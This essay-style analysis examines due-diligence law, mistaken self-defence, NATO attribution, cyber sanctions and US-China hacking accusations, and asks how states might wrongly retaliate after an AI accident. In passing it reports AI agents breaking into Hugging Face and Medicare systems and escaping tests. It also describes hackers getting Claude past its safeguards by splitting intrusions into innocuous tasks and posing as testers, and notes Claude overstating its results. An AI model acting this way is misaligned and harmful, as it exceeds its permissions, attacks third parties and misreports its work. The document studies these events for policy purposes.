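The best-known case on this duty was brought against Albania. In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and more than 40 sailors died. The International Court of Justice never established who had laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and gave no warning. The Court ruled in 1949 that no state may knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts that violate other states' rights.

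Britain had meanwhile sent ships back to sweep the channel without Albania's permission, partly to collect evidence. The Court ruled that this violated Albanian sovereignty. A court might rule the same way against a government that breaks into a foreign AI company's servers to find out what happened, however good its reasons.

The Tallinn Manual concludes that a state which knows of seriously harmful cyber activity on its territory must take feasible steps to end it. Most of the manual's experts did not think the state had to monitor its networks for such activity. France and the Netherlands treat this duty of "due diligence" as binding law in cyberspace, but Britain and Israel are not convinced that states have accepted it as law.

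Under the stricter reading, if Hugging Face had been a foreign company, the US government would have had to act once it learned that OpenAI's agents were attacking the company. The government would hardly have been at fault before then, since OpenAI itself did not know about the attack. A later accident would be harder to excuse, now that governments know agents can escape from tests.

A breach of due diligence would still not justify war. The victim state could take countermeasures, which are normally unlawful acts that stop short of force, but it would usually have to call on the other state to comply first. The International Law Commission warns that a state taking countermeasures on its own assessment does so at its own risk, because it breaks the law itself if it has the facts wrong.

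### Force used by mistake

International lawyers disagree about whether the same strictness applies to self-defence. On one view, the words "if an armed attack occurs" are literal, so a state has no right of self-defence if no armed attack has occurred, however convincing the evidence looked. The Court's judgment on the oil platforms partly supports this reading, because it called the requirement of necessity "strict and objective" and left states no discretion over it.

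By contrast, the Tallinn Manual would judge a government by whether its belief was reasonable given the information it had at the time, not by what emerged later. The international lawyer Marko Milanovic tentatively accepts a limited excuse for honest and reasonable mistakes in on-the-spot reactions.

The main precedent is from July 1988, when the crew of the American cruiser Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The United States suggested that such a mistake need not make a state legally responsible, and several other governments seemed to agree. Iran took the case to the International Court of Justice, but the two countries settled in 1996 before the court ruled.

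Even if the excuse exists, it is hard to apply to retaliation after an AI accident. The crew of the Vincennes had minutes to decide, but Rama's government had 54 days, and a government with that much time cannot easily claim that it had no chance to check. A reasonable government would presumably compare the incident with failures elsewhere, question the suspected state and company, and preserve the logs. Since the break-ins of 2026, it would probably also have to consider whether an AI agent had acted in a way nobody intended.

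A machine could also make the mistake. A navy might deploy underwater drones that fire when they detect an attack, and a drone might mistake a foreign warship's lawful passage for one and sink the ship. The lawyers who allow for reasonable mistakes would look at what the navy did beforehand, including how thoroughly it had tested the drones and whether it had tried to hack them. If a third state had secretly tampered with the drones' training data, the navy's government would have to convince the victim state of this quickly, probably by showing it the evidence. The government might owe compensation even if it had done nothing unlawful.

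### NATO's condition in 2001

NATO has invoked Article 5 only once. On 12 September 2001, the day after the terrorist attacks on New York and Washington, the North Atlantic Council agreed that Article 5 would cover the attacks if they proved to have been directed from abroad. On 2 October an American official, Frank Taylor, briefed the allies in a classified session on the evidence against al-Qaeda. NATO's secretary general, George Robertson, announced afterwards that the condition had been met. The American and British bombing of Afghanistan began on 7 October.

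The allies showed their support immediately and postponed the finding of fact for 20 days. This would be a good model for an attack of uncertain origin, since a government under pressure to act can tell its public that the alliance supports it.

The condition would need rewriting for an AI accident. In 2001 nobody doubted that the attacks were deliberate, so the allies had to ask only where they came from. A runaway AI agent might come from abroad without anyone there having directed it to attack, and a hurried council could overlook the difference. A better condition would require the allies to establish that the event was an attack, that a particular state was responsible and that the state intended it. The allies in 2001 also relied on evidence that the victim selected and presented. That was probably unavoidable, but a victim that had mistaken an accident for an attack would present its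 evidence just as sincerely.

### Whether consensus restrains an alliance

Consensus gives every ally a chance to catch a mistake, but this helps less when few allies have their own evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each member that checks independently has a 10% chance of spotting and blocking a false attribution. If all 31 other members check, the chance that none of them blocks it is 0.9³¹, or about 4%. If only three have intelligence services able to check and the rest follow them, the chance is 0.9³, or about 73%.

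NATO is probably closer to the second case. Its 2022 statement relied on the conclusions of Albania and other allies, and Albania and the United States based theirs partly on a shared investigation. That investigation seems to have been sound. If it had been wrong, the sanctions, the NATO statement and Albania's letter to the Security Council would all have contained the same error, and a reader might have mistaken them for separate confirmations.

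The need for consensus can also block a correct finding. If each of the 31 allies has a 5% chance of objecting to a sound attribution, perhaps because it trades heavily with the culprit, the chance that nobody objects is about 20%. According to Stanford FSI's *We Aren't Clashing into a Cyber Pearl Harbor*, disagreements over who was responsible and what counted as an attack kept NATO from reaching a conclusion about the cyberattacks on Estonia in 2007.

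The same article presents the opposite failure as the greater concern: alliance commitments and public anger could turn a minor incident into a war, much as they did after the assassination in Sarajevo in 1914. It proposes a compulsory 72-hour pause before allies invoke collective defence, during which a multinational team would establish the facts. Three days would let tempers cool but may be too short to identify an AI accident. OpenAI took longer than that to discover its agents' part in both the Hugging Face and Medicare break-ins.

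A pause would also not bind a member that acted alone. Article 51 allows a state to defend itself without its allies' approval, and NATO has no power to stop it. Suppose a member blames Russia for an AI accident and sabotages a Russian power station, and Russia responds with missiles. Legally, the member might have committed the first armed attack, and Russia might have been entitled to defend itself within limits. But the Council would be meeting while missiles were landing on allied territory, and few governments would want to spend that meeting debating who had caused the original failure.

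## Sony, SolarWinds and punishment by sanctions, indictments and expulsions

Governments that blame another state for a cyberattack have usually responded with sanctions, expulsions and criminal charges rather than with force. The United States did so after the hacks of Sony Pictures in 2014, the Democratic Party in 2016 and the software company SolarWinds in 2020, and it probably blamed the right state each time. A state wrongly blamed for an AI accident would most likely face the same penalties, some of which are hard to reverse.

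### Sony Pictures

In late November 2014, hackers calling themselves the Guardians of Peace disabled thousands of computers at Sony Pictures and stole its data. They then threatened cinemas that planned to show *The Interview*, a comedy about a plot to kill North Korea's leader. Sony called the FBI within hours, and on 19 December, 25 days after the attack became apparent, the bureau blamed North Korea. The US Department of Justice's *Update in Sony Investigation* gives three reasons:

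- The malware that wiped Sony's data resembled earlier North Korean malware in its code, encryption and methods of deletion.
- Internet addresses written into the malware had communicated with known North Korean infrastructure.
- The tools resembled those in a 2013 attack on South Korean banks and media.

The FBI withheld other evidence to protect its sources. On 27 December the head of Norse, a security company, told CNN that North Korea was "unequivocally" not responsible, according to Rogers Park Bench (2014), a blog that collected press reports. Norse suspected disgruntled employees. It was reasonable to doubt the published evidence, since two of the FBI's three reasons were resemblances between programs, and the makers of Olympic Destroyer later faked such resemblances to incriminate North Korea. But Norse was at least as confident as the FBI, and later evidence did not support its theory.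 In January 2015 the FBI's director said that the hackers had sometimes failed to hide connections from North Korean addresses. In 2018 prosecutors charged a North Korean programmer, Park Jin Hyok, in a long complaint that traced the attackers' email and social media accounts.

President Barack Obama imposed sanctions on 2 January 2015, two weeks after the accusation, without waiting for that evidence. IR-IA's *US announces new sanctions against North Korea* reports that his treasury secretary acknowledged the FBI was still investigating. In Dwyer's *President Obama Sanctions North Korea After Sony Cyberattack* (2015), officials said the United States had never before imposed sanctions over a direct cyberattack on an American company.

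The new order let the Treasury freeze the assets of any North Korean government or ruling-party official, according to *President Obama Authorizes Sanctions Against North Korea* (2015). The Treasury did not have to link the official to the Sony attack. It listed ten people and three organisations, but the organisations were already under American sanctions, so Sanction Law's *Treasury Rings in the New Year with DPRK Sanctions* calls the result "a bit anticlimactic". The mild penalty made acting early less risky. The sanctions would have been easy to keep even if the FBI had later decided that North Korea was not responsible, because the White House's *Executive Order 13687* (2015) also cited United Nations resolutions on the country's weapons programmes.

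### The expulsions of 2016

On 7 October 2016 American officials publicly blamed Russia for hacking intended to interfere in the presidential election. Obama announced his main response 83 days later, the same day the government sent out the list of internet addresses that led to the false alarm in Vermont. According to the White House's *Actions in Response to Russian Malicious Cyber Activity and Harassment* (2016), he sanctioned two Russian intelligence services, four officers from one of those services, and three companies. He also gave 35 Russian officials 72 hours to leave the country and closed two Russian compounds. PBS NewsHour pointed out at the time that the intelligence agencies had not yet published their evidence.

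The White House presented the expulsions as a response to Russia's harassment of American diplomats, but the State Department also cited the election interference, according to The Gazette. If the hacking accusation had proved false, Washington could still have cited the harassment to keep the Russians out. A government that imposes one penalty for several offences has less reason to reverse it when one accusation proves wrong.

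President Vladimir Putin initially declined to retaliate, apparently hoping for better relations under Donald Trump. In July 2017, after Congress voted for more sanctions, he ordered the United States to cut 755 staff from its missions in Russia. Washington then made Russia close its consulate in San Francisco. In 2025, Russia was still asking for the return of its compounds.

### SolarWinds

In 2020 hackers hid malicious code in updates to Orion, a SolarWinds program that organisations use to manage their networks. American agencies said on 5 January 2021 that the operation was "likely of Russian origin". On 15 April, 100 days later, they named Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, with "high confidence". In American intelligence reports, that phrase describes the quality of the evidence and does not mean certainty.

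The penalties came the same day. According to the White House's *Imposing Costs for Harmful Foreign Activities by the Russian Government* (2021), the United States expelled ten Russian officials and, starting in June, barred American financial institutions from buying new bonds directly from the Russian state. It also sanctioned six Russian technology companies that it said supported Russian intelligence. It formally listed them for operating in Russia's technology sector, so the listings did not legally depend on who had hacked SolarWinds.

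Intelligence agencies had only "low to moderate confidence" in another accusation, that Russian officers had encouraged Taliban attacks on American troops, partly because it relied on what detainees had said. In the White House's *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials on Russia* (2021), officials said they had raised the matter with Moscow but had not tied any of the penalties announced that day to it. A government unsure whether an AI accident was an attack could likewise ask the suspected state for an explanation without punishing it.

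On the same call, a reporter asked why the SolarWinds hack deserved punishment when the United States and its allies also spy on other countries' networks. An official replied that the SVR could have spied on or disrupted more than 16,000 systems. A stray AI agent inside thousands of networks could provoke the same fear even if it had only copied files.

The Kremlin promised to reciprocate, according to FCW's *White House sanctions Russia over SolarWinds campaign, election interference* (2021). Russia soon expelled ten Americans, but the dispute didn't escalate further, and Putin met President Joe Biden in Geneva two months later.

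### What each penalty requires

| Penalty | Legal basis | Who decides | Proof required | Typical speed | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expulsion | Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations | The host government | None, and it need not give a reason | Days | The government accepts new diplomats |
| US cyber sanctions | A 1977 emergency powers law and an executive order of 2015 | The president and the Treasury | Reason to believe that the target meets the criteria | Weeks or months | Petition to the Treasury, or a lawsuit |
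| EU cyber sanctions | A Council decision of 2019 | All member states, unanimously | Stated reasons with enough evidence to survive a court challenge | Often more than a year | Review by the Council, a lawsuit, or expiry |
| US indictment | Criminal law | Prosecutors and a grand jury | Probable cause to charge; proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict | Often years | Prosecutors ask a court to dismiss the case |

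Indictments take the longest because prosecutors are supposed to bring charges only if they expect to win with evidence they can show in court. They charged Park nearly four years after the Sony attack, and twelve Russian officers about 18 months after the 2016 expulsions. But foreign intelligence officers rarely appear for trial, so usually nobody cross-examines the witnesses.

American sanctions have become easier to impose. The original sanctions order covered only "significant" malicious activity, but Biden removed that threshold in January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Changes to National Cyber Policy in the Trump Administration*. In June 2025 Trump limited the order to foreigners (Jackson, 2025, *Trump Guts Biden-Era Cyber Order, Ends Sanctions for Domestic Hackers*). The United States has used sanctions in several recent cases, including in response to Salt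 Typhoon, a Chinese espionage campaign against telephone companies.

The EU clearly wrote its rules for deliberate attacks. The preamble to the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision concerning restrictive measures against cyber-attacks* (2019) says that sanctions should focus on attacks that are "wilfully carried out". It adds that sanctioning a person or company does not amount to blaming a state, and that each member state decides for itself whether to assign such blame. But the operative articles, reproduced in the Council's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2019/797* (2019), define a cyberattack as unauthorised access or interference and do not mention intent. They also cover people who facilitate an attack "by action or omission", which a hostile reader could apply to a developer that had failed to restrain its AI agents. The American order is looser still, because parts of it cover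 activity with a harmful "purpose or effect", so harm without intent might be enough.

The EU listed its first targets in July 2020. They included Russian officers whom Dutch intelligence had caught in April 2018 trying to hack the chemical weapons watchdog in The Hague, so the EU took 27 months to punish even a foiled attack with named suspects. In March 2026 the EU listed two Chinese companies, Integrity Technology Group and Anxun, and one Iranian company. China told the EU to "correct its erroneous approach", according to Insurance Journal (2026). The United States had sanctioned Integrity Technology 14 months before the EU did and charged Anxun employees a year before the EU listing.

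The largest round of sanctions came on 13 July 2026, when the Council of the European Union's *Council Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1714* (2026) added eight people and four entities, including a pro-Russian group that had attacked a Danish water utility 19 months earlier. On the same day, the EU blamed a centre of Russia's FSB security service for espionage and sabotage and coordinated its cyber sanctions with Britain's for the first time, according to *Exposing Russia's malicious cyber ecosystem* (2026), published by the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS.

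EU listings lapse unless renewed. In May 2026 the member states extended the existing ones for a year, according to Digital Watch's *Council of the EU extends cyber sanctions framework until 2027*. US listings stay in force until the Treasury or a court removes them.

A government should require more proof for a penalty that is harder to undo. Under the retaliation threshold of *C*/(*B* + *C*), a penalty that does a quarter as much harm to an innocent state as it does good against a guilty one requires a probability of guilt above 20%. If the mistake lasts for years and the harm grows to equal the benefit, the threshold rises to 50%. A government that expects to correct its errors quickly, but rarely does, will therefore punish on too little evidence.

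### Looking for a penalty withdrawn as mistaken

No government appears to have ended a cyber sanctions listing by admitting that it had blamed the wrong party. In March 2026 the United States removed two people and four companies that it had accused of helping to evade sanctions, but Global Sanctions' *US removes 2 people and 4 entities from cyber sanctions list* (2026) reports no finding of error. OFAC (2024), the Treasury office that manages the list, explained a July 2024 removal only by saying that "circumstances no longer warrant" the listing. The US Department of the Treasury described the 84 names it removed from its main list in July 2026 as outdated or no longer priorities.

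This could mean that the listings were accurate, but the procedure also makes errors hard to expose. A sanctioned person can petition the Treasury repeatedly and then sue, according to *Diegelmann v. Yellen* (2024), a case about Russian metals in the US District Court for the District of Columbia. The judge read the classified evidence privately and upheld the sanctions. In another case, the same court held that a foreigner without substantial ties to the United States had no constitutional right to see such evidence. An appeals court ruling published by FindLaw required a sanctioned man to show that the reason for listing him "was never true or is no longer true". A foreign AI company could try to show this with its own logs, but it might not know which secret claim it had to rebut.

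The most relevant reversal involved Tornado Cash, a software service that North Korean hackers had used to hide the origin of stolen cryptocurrency. The Treasury sanctioned it in 2022. Part of the service was code that nobody could alter or switch off. An appeals court ruled in November 2024 that this code was not property the Treasury could block, and the Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025. The court did not find that the Treasury had the facts wrong, but its reasoning suggests that officials would struggle to sanction an AI agent that nobody controls, and might look for a company or government to punish instead.

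Two cases outside cybersecurity show how long a correction can take. In May 2015 American agents arrested Xi Xiaoxing, a physicist in Philadelphia, for allegedly sending China the design of a restricted device. Prosecutors dropped the case four months later, after other physicists explained that the drawings did not show that device. In 2001 the United Nations listed Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, as a suspected supporter of al-Qaeda, and it did not remove him for 11 years. In 2013 the EU's highest court found that the evidence did not justify the EU's sanctions against him. Xi could challenge specific evidence in an American court, which a foreign official or company facing secret evidence usually cannot do.

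### Whether cyber operations lead to force

Research on past cyber operations is fairly reassuring. In *The Dynamics of Cyber Conflict between Rival Antagonists*, Valeriano and Maness (2014) looked for publicly known incidents between hostile pairs of states from 2001 to 2011. They found incidents in only 20 of 126 pairs, and these were mostly limited in scale. The study covers what governments did, so it cannot show whether they held back because the attacks were digital or because the attacks did little harm.

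*Escalation firebreaks in the cyber, conventional, and nuclear domains* (Kreps and Schneider, 2019) addressed that problem with a survey experiment that randomly varied how the United States was attacked while keeping the effects comparable. Americans were less willing to support retaliation by force after a cyberattack than after other attacks, even when they thought the damage was similar. But people answering a survey may not react as a government would after a real disaster.

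Drawing on American disputes with other powers, Lonergan and Lonergan (2023) argue in *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace* that cyber operations are poor tools for escalation because they often take a long time to prepare, have uncertain and limited effects, and depend on secrecy. Leaders may even use them to avoid violence. After Iran shot down an American drone in June 2019, Trump called off air strikes, and the United States reportedly carried out a cyber operation instead.

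The best-known exception came in May 2019, when Israel bombed a building in Gaza that it said housed Hamas's cyber unit. Israel said it had already stopped the unit's cyberattack. The two sides were also exchanging rockets and air strikes that weekend, so the hacking did not start the violence. In 2015, an American drone strike in Syria killed Junaid Hussain, a hacker for Islamic State, but the United States was already at war with the group.

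Secrecy limits all of this research, because researchers cannot count a covert reprisal that neither side admits. When Obama announced the 2016 penalties, he said that some further measures "will not be publicized" (White House, 2016).

### Whether an AI accident would be different

Past restraint is weak evidence of how a state would respond to an accident that kills many people, because hardly any known cyber operation has killed anyone. Even for nonfatal incidents, a hundred without a military response would leave some doubt about the risk. If each had a 3% chance of provoking one, the chance of seeing none would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. The experiment by Kreps and Schneider suggests that some restraint might continue after serious damage, but players in Harding's wargame called for immediate strikes on Iran after thousands of simulated deaths.

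The Lonergans' reasons also apply less well to an accident. A state can plan an operation to stay below its rival's red lines, whereas a stray agent has no such plan. Long preparation gives a state time to reconsider, but OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face within days, and nobody at the company had decided to attack it.

If an AI accident spread across borders, several affected governments might each blame their own rival, and retaliation by one could look to the others like part of the original attack. But widespread damage could also reveal the mistake if the suspected state was among the victims.

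A government that imposes sanctions also assumes that the target can stop the harm. In April 2021 American officials warned that they would use further powers if Russia's behaviour continued. A state wrongly blamed for a runaway agent could not comply with such a warning. Each new incident would look like defiance, and the accusing government would feel pressure to move from expulsions and sanctions to more forceful measures.

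## Accusations between the United States and China

If an unexplained AI incident occurred in the United States or China, the other country would be an obvious suspect, because the two governments have accused each other of hacking for more than a decade. In May 2014 the US Justice Department charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies to steal trade secrets. China called the charges fabricated and suspended a joint working group on cybersecurity. The United States has since accused China of hacking power, water and telephone networks as well as stealing trade secrets, and China now makes similar accusations in return.

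### Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon

In May 2023 the United States and its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance accused a Chinese state group, which Microsoft had named Volt Typhoon, of breaking into American infrastructure. According to The Indian Express' *How China-linked hackers targeted NASA, Senate and US critical networks*, US officials said that China had entered military transport networks, water plants and power companies, possibly to sabotage an American response to an invasion of Taiwan, and that they saw no legitimate reason for such access. There is no public sign that anyone has used the access to cause damage, so the sabotage accusation depends on an inference about China's plans.

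The American government published extensive technical evidence. CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, issued an advisory with an analysis of the malware and a file of clues that other organisations could search for in their own networks. The Justice Department also disrupted a network of hijacked devices that the hackers had used to hide. The published evidence helps defenders find the same intruders, but it does not prove who directed them.

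Volt Typhoon's hackers mostly "live off the land", using tools already present on the victim's computers. This makes them hard to tell apart from ordinary administrators, and could make them hard to tell apart from an AI agent too. If an agent accidentally shut down a water plant, investigators searching the plant's network for intruders might find a Chinese hacker who had been there for years but had nothing to do with the failure. The investigators of the Illinois pump blamed a five-month-old login that turned out to be harmless, and a real intruder would be much harder to rule out.

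The Salt Typhoon campaign against telephone companies became public in 2024. Its targets included Donald Trump and JD Vance, who were then running for president and vice president. The United States imposed sanctions, and in August 2025 it published an advisory with Spain and other countries. According to a reporter's question in China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the US Ganging up with Allies* (2025), the advisory accused Chinese state hackers of breaking into networks around the world since at least 2021 and named three entities.

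### China's counter-accusations

China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center (CVERC) published three reports in 2024 that called Volt Typhoon an American invention. The first, CVERC's *Volt Typhoon* (2024), argued that the evidence pointed more towards criminals, and that American agencies had made up the story to get larger budgets. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, reports that CVERC linked the hackers to a ransomware gang called Dark Power. The second report, summarised by China Daily (2024), claimed that the agencies also wanted Congress to renew Section 702, which allows surveillance without a warrant, and that hackers backed by the US government had carried out more than 45 million attacks between May 2023 and January 2024.

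Outside analysts were unconvinced. The American security company Trellix said the first report misrepresented its research, according to The Record's *Beijing accused of misusing Western research*. Trellix sells protection against foreign hackers, so it has an interest in the dispute, but it is well placed to say what its own research found. American agencies may also gain money and powers from a foreign threat, but that does not show they invented this one.

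In the third report, CVERC (2024) accused the United States of using a toolkit to disguise its own attacks as those of other countries, and called Volt Typhoon a "political farce". SentinelLABS's *China's Influence Ops*, from the research arm of another American security company, found no new evidence in the report, only old leaked intelligence documents. According to SentinelLABS, a Chinese company routinely publishes an analysis of such leaks, which CVERC helps to write or later expands on. Even so, an official who believes that Washington forges digital evidence would have reason to distrust any log that an American AI company offered as proof of an accident.

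China has also begun to name suspects, much as American prosecutors do. In April 2025, police in Harbin accused three people, whom they described as NSA agents, of attacking computer systems used for the Asian Winter Games, which the city hosted that February.

A more serious charge followed on 19 October 2025, when China's Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of attacking the National Time Service Center, which keeps the country's standard time. According to Bloomberg Law's *China Says It Found Evidence of US Cyber Attack on State Agency* (2025), the ministry claimed to have "irrefutable evidence". It said the NSA exploited weaknesses in employees' phones from March 2022 and used stolen logins to enter the centre's computers from April 2023. Fortune (2025) reports that the ministry counted 42 types of "special cyberattack weapons". Communications, finance and power systems need accurate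 clocks, and Cui (2025), in *Ministry exposes US plot to tamper with Beijing Time*, lists power cuts and even failed space launches among the harms the ministry said could have resulted.

The security company Rescana (2025) reviewed the first press reports and found no technical evidence in the public disclosures. It also noted that the US embassy did not directly address the allegations.

### GTG-1002

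On 13 November 2025 Anthropic accused a Chinese state-sponsored group of using its Claude models to spy on other organisations. It called the group GTG-1002 and said it had "high confidence" in the attribution. Governments and security companies usually make such accusations, but this one came from an AI developer, which used records of how its customers had used its product.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how the hackers built a program that divided each intrusion into small tasks and passed them to copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Each task looked harmless by itself, and the hackers claimed to work for a security company testing its clients' defences. After a person specified a target, Claude mapped the target's network, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them and tried stolen passwords.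 It then sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service.

People decided when to move from scouting to breaking in, whether to use stolen passwords, and what data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person reviewed its findings for two to ten minutes. Claude sometimes claimed to have passwords that did not work, or presented public information as a discovery, so the hackers had to check its results. They targeted about 30 organisations and got into what Anthropic calls "a handful", which VentureBeat puts at four.

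Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September and spent ten days tracing its extent. It banned the accounts, warned affected organisations and contacted the authorities. Its report does not explain why the company blamed China. The report also contains no indicators of compromise, the addresses and file details that let defenders look for the same intruder. The University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* points out that good incident reports usually include them.

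Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, gave some reasons for the attribution in an interview for CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. The hackers' infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state groups, and their targets matched the likely goals of the Ministry of State Security. They mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and apparently stopped for a Chinese holiday. Klein said there was more evidence he could not reveal, and Anthropic had shared indicators privately with companies and research labs. Those recipients may have been able to check part of the attribution, but the public and the Chinese government could not.

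Most critics objected to other parts of the report. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, said it contained nothing defenders could act on. Jen Easterly, a former head of CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the campaign but said it was still unclear which tasks AI had sped up. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, two academics doubted that the AI had worked as independently as Anthropic claimed. A day after the announcement, Anthropic corrected its claim that Claude had made "thousands of requests per second". At the peak, Claude had made thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

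Tiffany Saade, a researcher at the technology company Cisco, raised a doubt about who the hackers were. She told CyberScoop that a Chinese state group could have built its own system and had little reason to use an American one whose owner was likely to catch it. She suggested that the hackers wanted publicity to send Washington a message. A contractor could also have simply chosen the best tool available. An impostor could have wanted China to take the blame, though no public evidence supports that.

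The reasons Klein gave are fairly good evidence against an accident, because a runaway agent at a Chinese company would probably leave a different pattern:

| Clue in the GTG-1002 case | What a runaway agent might show |
|---|---|
| Infrastructure and methods shared with earlier state hackers | Probably little overlap, unless it had taken over the same machines |
| Targets of interest to Chinese intelligence | A similar list, if its task concerned governments or advanced technology |
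| Office hours, free weekends and a holiday | Activity at any hour, as when OpenAI's agents worked through a weekend at Hugging Face |

But the activity followed office hours only because people still had to direct the work. If hackers automate those decisions too, a deliberate campaign will also run through the night, and investigators will lose one of the easiest ways to tell it from an accident.

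*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on November 14, 2025* (2025), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, records China's response. Lin said that he was not familiar with the details and rejected "groundless accusations". Judging by the published report alone, his complaint about missing evidence was fair. The attribution still spread, and *China’s AI-Powered Anthropic Hack Is Just the Beginning*, published the following week by the Council on Foreign Relations, a leading American think tank, presents it as fact in its opening summary.

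An AI company can see things that nobody else can, including its customers' instructions, but Anthropic acknowledges that it could see only how the hackers used Claude. It also has a commercial interest, since its report recommends Claude for cyber defence. According to The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025), Anthropic had tightened its terms of service two months earlier to deny access to people in places where it doesn't sell its products, such as China. These facts don't make the attribution wrong, but a Chinese official could easily use them to dismiss it.

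Anthropic later used more cautious wording. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), it refers to a "suspected state-sponsored campaign" that it documented in November 2025, apparently the same one, but does not say whether its confidence has changed.

### The accusations of 2026

On 26 August 2026 the FBI and the Justice Department accused a group called QTFY of hacking American agencies and infrastructure since 2018. According to CyberScoop's *Officials disrupt Chinese espionage operation that hit multiple federal agencies*, they published an FBI agent's sworn statement, seized three internet domains and released indicators of compromise. The agent identified a company in Nanjing as the group's front, and The Indian Express reports that its alleged customers included the Chinese military and the Ministry of State Security. The FBI and the Justice Department published much more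 evidence than Anthropic had.

Some news reports exaggerated the damage. KSL's *US says Chinese hackers broke into Justice Department, NASA, Federal Reserve, Senate* lists the Senate among the break-ins, although CyberScoop reports that the attempt on the Senate failed. This kind of error matters little when officials have had years to prepare their case, but it could matter a great deal in the first hours after an unexplained failure.

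The group's methods also show why tracing an intrusion to a particular machine may reveal little about who is responsible. ITPro's *US claims Chinese hackers breached Justice Department, Federal Reserve, NASA* explains that QTFY hid its location by sending traffic through infected household devices and rented servers. QTFY sold its services to several customers, so investigators who recognised its equipment would still have to find out which customer had used it.

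China responded the next day with an accusation of its own. Global Times' *US statement lacks factual evidence and turns facts on their head* (2026) quotes Lin as calling the United States the world's biggest "hacking and surveillance empire". He accused it of attacking the National Time Service Center to prepare for large-scale sabotage. He added that Washington had never responded to that charge, according to Feng's *China rejects US cyber smear; experts, firms expose persistent US APT attacks* (2026).

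On 8 September, American agencies accused four Chinese AI companies of "distillation", or training their own models on the outputs of American ones. According to AP's *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026), the agencies said the companies did this "likely with Chinese government awareness". Awareness is far less than the control that would make a company's conduct an act of the state. But officials who assume Beijing knows what its AI companies are doing would be slow to believe that one of those companies' agents had escaped unnoticed.

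Bosch (2026) reports in *China-Linked Hackers Suspected in AI-Assisted Breaches of Federal Agencies* that in December, American officials suspected hackers linked to China of using an AI framework called ARTEX to get into systems at the CIA, the FBI and the Department of Agriculture. Nothing suggests that these breaches were accidents. But if an accident happened in the same networks, officials would now suspect hackers linked to China before the investigation began.

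Anthropic's September 2026 report gives a reason to avoid hasty accusations. The company no longer considers an attacker's sophistication a reliable clue to its identity, since AI lets individuals do work that once required a state's resources. One group of Chinese-speaking hackers targeted about 50 organisations, found previously unknown flaws in a major security product and took citizens' records from a government agency in Southeast Asia. Two of its members were undergraduates, and Anthropic names no government behind the group. The victims might easily have assumed that a state had attacked them.

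### What a denial is worth

Each government already expects a particular kind of attack. After Volt Typhoon, American officials would suspect China if water or power failed during a crisis over Taiwan. Chinese officials who believe the NSA attacked the time centre would suspect it again if clocks or communications failed. An AI accident in one of these systems would look like the attack that officials had been warning about. Their suspicion would have some basis, since both countries do spy on each other's networks, but past intrusions don't show how often accidents happen.

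The record also makes denials less useful. China's Foreign Ministry gave nearly the same answer on Salt Typhoon and GTG-1002, saying that China opposes hacking, fights it according to law and rejects politically motivated accusations. It gave a similar answer when Britain sanctioned two Chinese companies, according to its *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the UK’s Sanctions on Two China-based Companies* (2025).

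A denial is weak evidence of innocence if a guilty government would probably deny responsibility too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that American officials think there is a 50% chance that China caused an incident, and that an innocent government would always deny responsibility. If a guilty government would deny it only half the time, then by Bayes' rule a denial lowers the probability of guilt to 0.25/(0.25 + 0.5), or about 33%. If a guilty government would deny it 95% of the time, the probability falls only to 0.475/(0.475 + 0.5), or about 49%. American silence is also weak evidence, because Washington would probably say little about an NSA operation whether or not it had taken place.

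After an accident, the ministry could do further harm by issuing its habitual denial before anyone in Beijing had asked the company responsible. The denial could be sincere, like OpenAI's mistaken one in the invented power-company case, and still discredit the correction that followed. "We are checking" would be easier to defend later. To persuade a suspicious government, the ministry would also need to offer something a guilty government would be reluctant to give, such as the agent's full logs.

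### Whether accusation has become routine

Both governments may have grown used to these disputes, which is somewhat reassuring. A Chinese expert quoted in Global Times' *China refutes US intelligence accusations of hacking* (2024) complained that American claims about cyber intrusions were becoming routine. Routine can be stabilising because each side knows roughly what to expect. Washington brings charges, imposes sanctions or seizes domains, and Beijing protests or makes a counter-accusation. When the United States charged 12 Chinese nationals in March 2025, a spokesman for Beijing replied by citing two alleged attacks on Chinese high-tech targets, according to Xinhua's *China rejects U.S. groundless accusations on cyberattack* (2025).

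The events of 2026 support this view. Despite the accusations of August and September, Trump and Xi Jinping, China's leader, met later in September and agreed to set up an AI incident channel. No accusation in this long exchange is known to have led to the use of force. An AI agent that only copied files from an American or Chinese ministry might therefore lead to little more than another indictment or press statement.

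This restraint is less reassuring about an accident that cut off power or killed people, partly because the two governments have usually chosen when to make their accusations. The FBI had been investigating QTFY since at least 2019, and China announced the attack on its time centre more than three years after it allegedly began. Officials could wait for a convenient moment and prepare for the other government's reply. If a city lost power, they would have to say something the same day, possibly in the middle of a dispute over Taiwan.

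## Cold War agreements on accidents and notification

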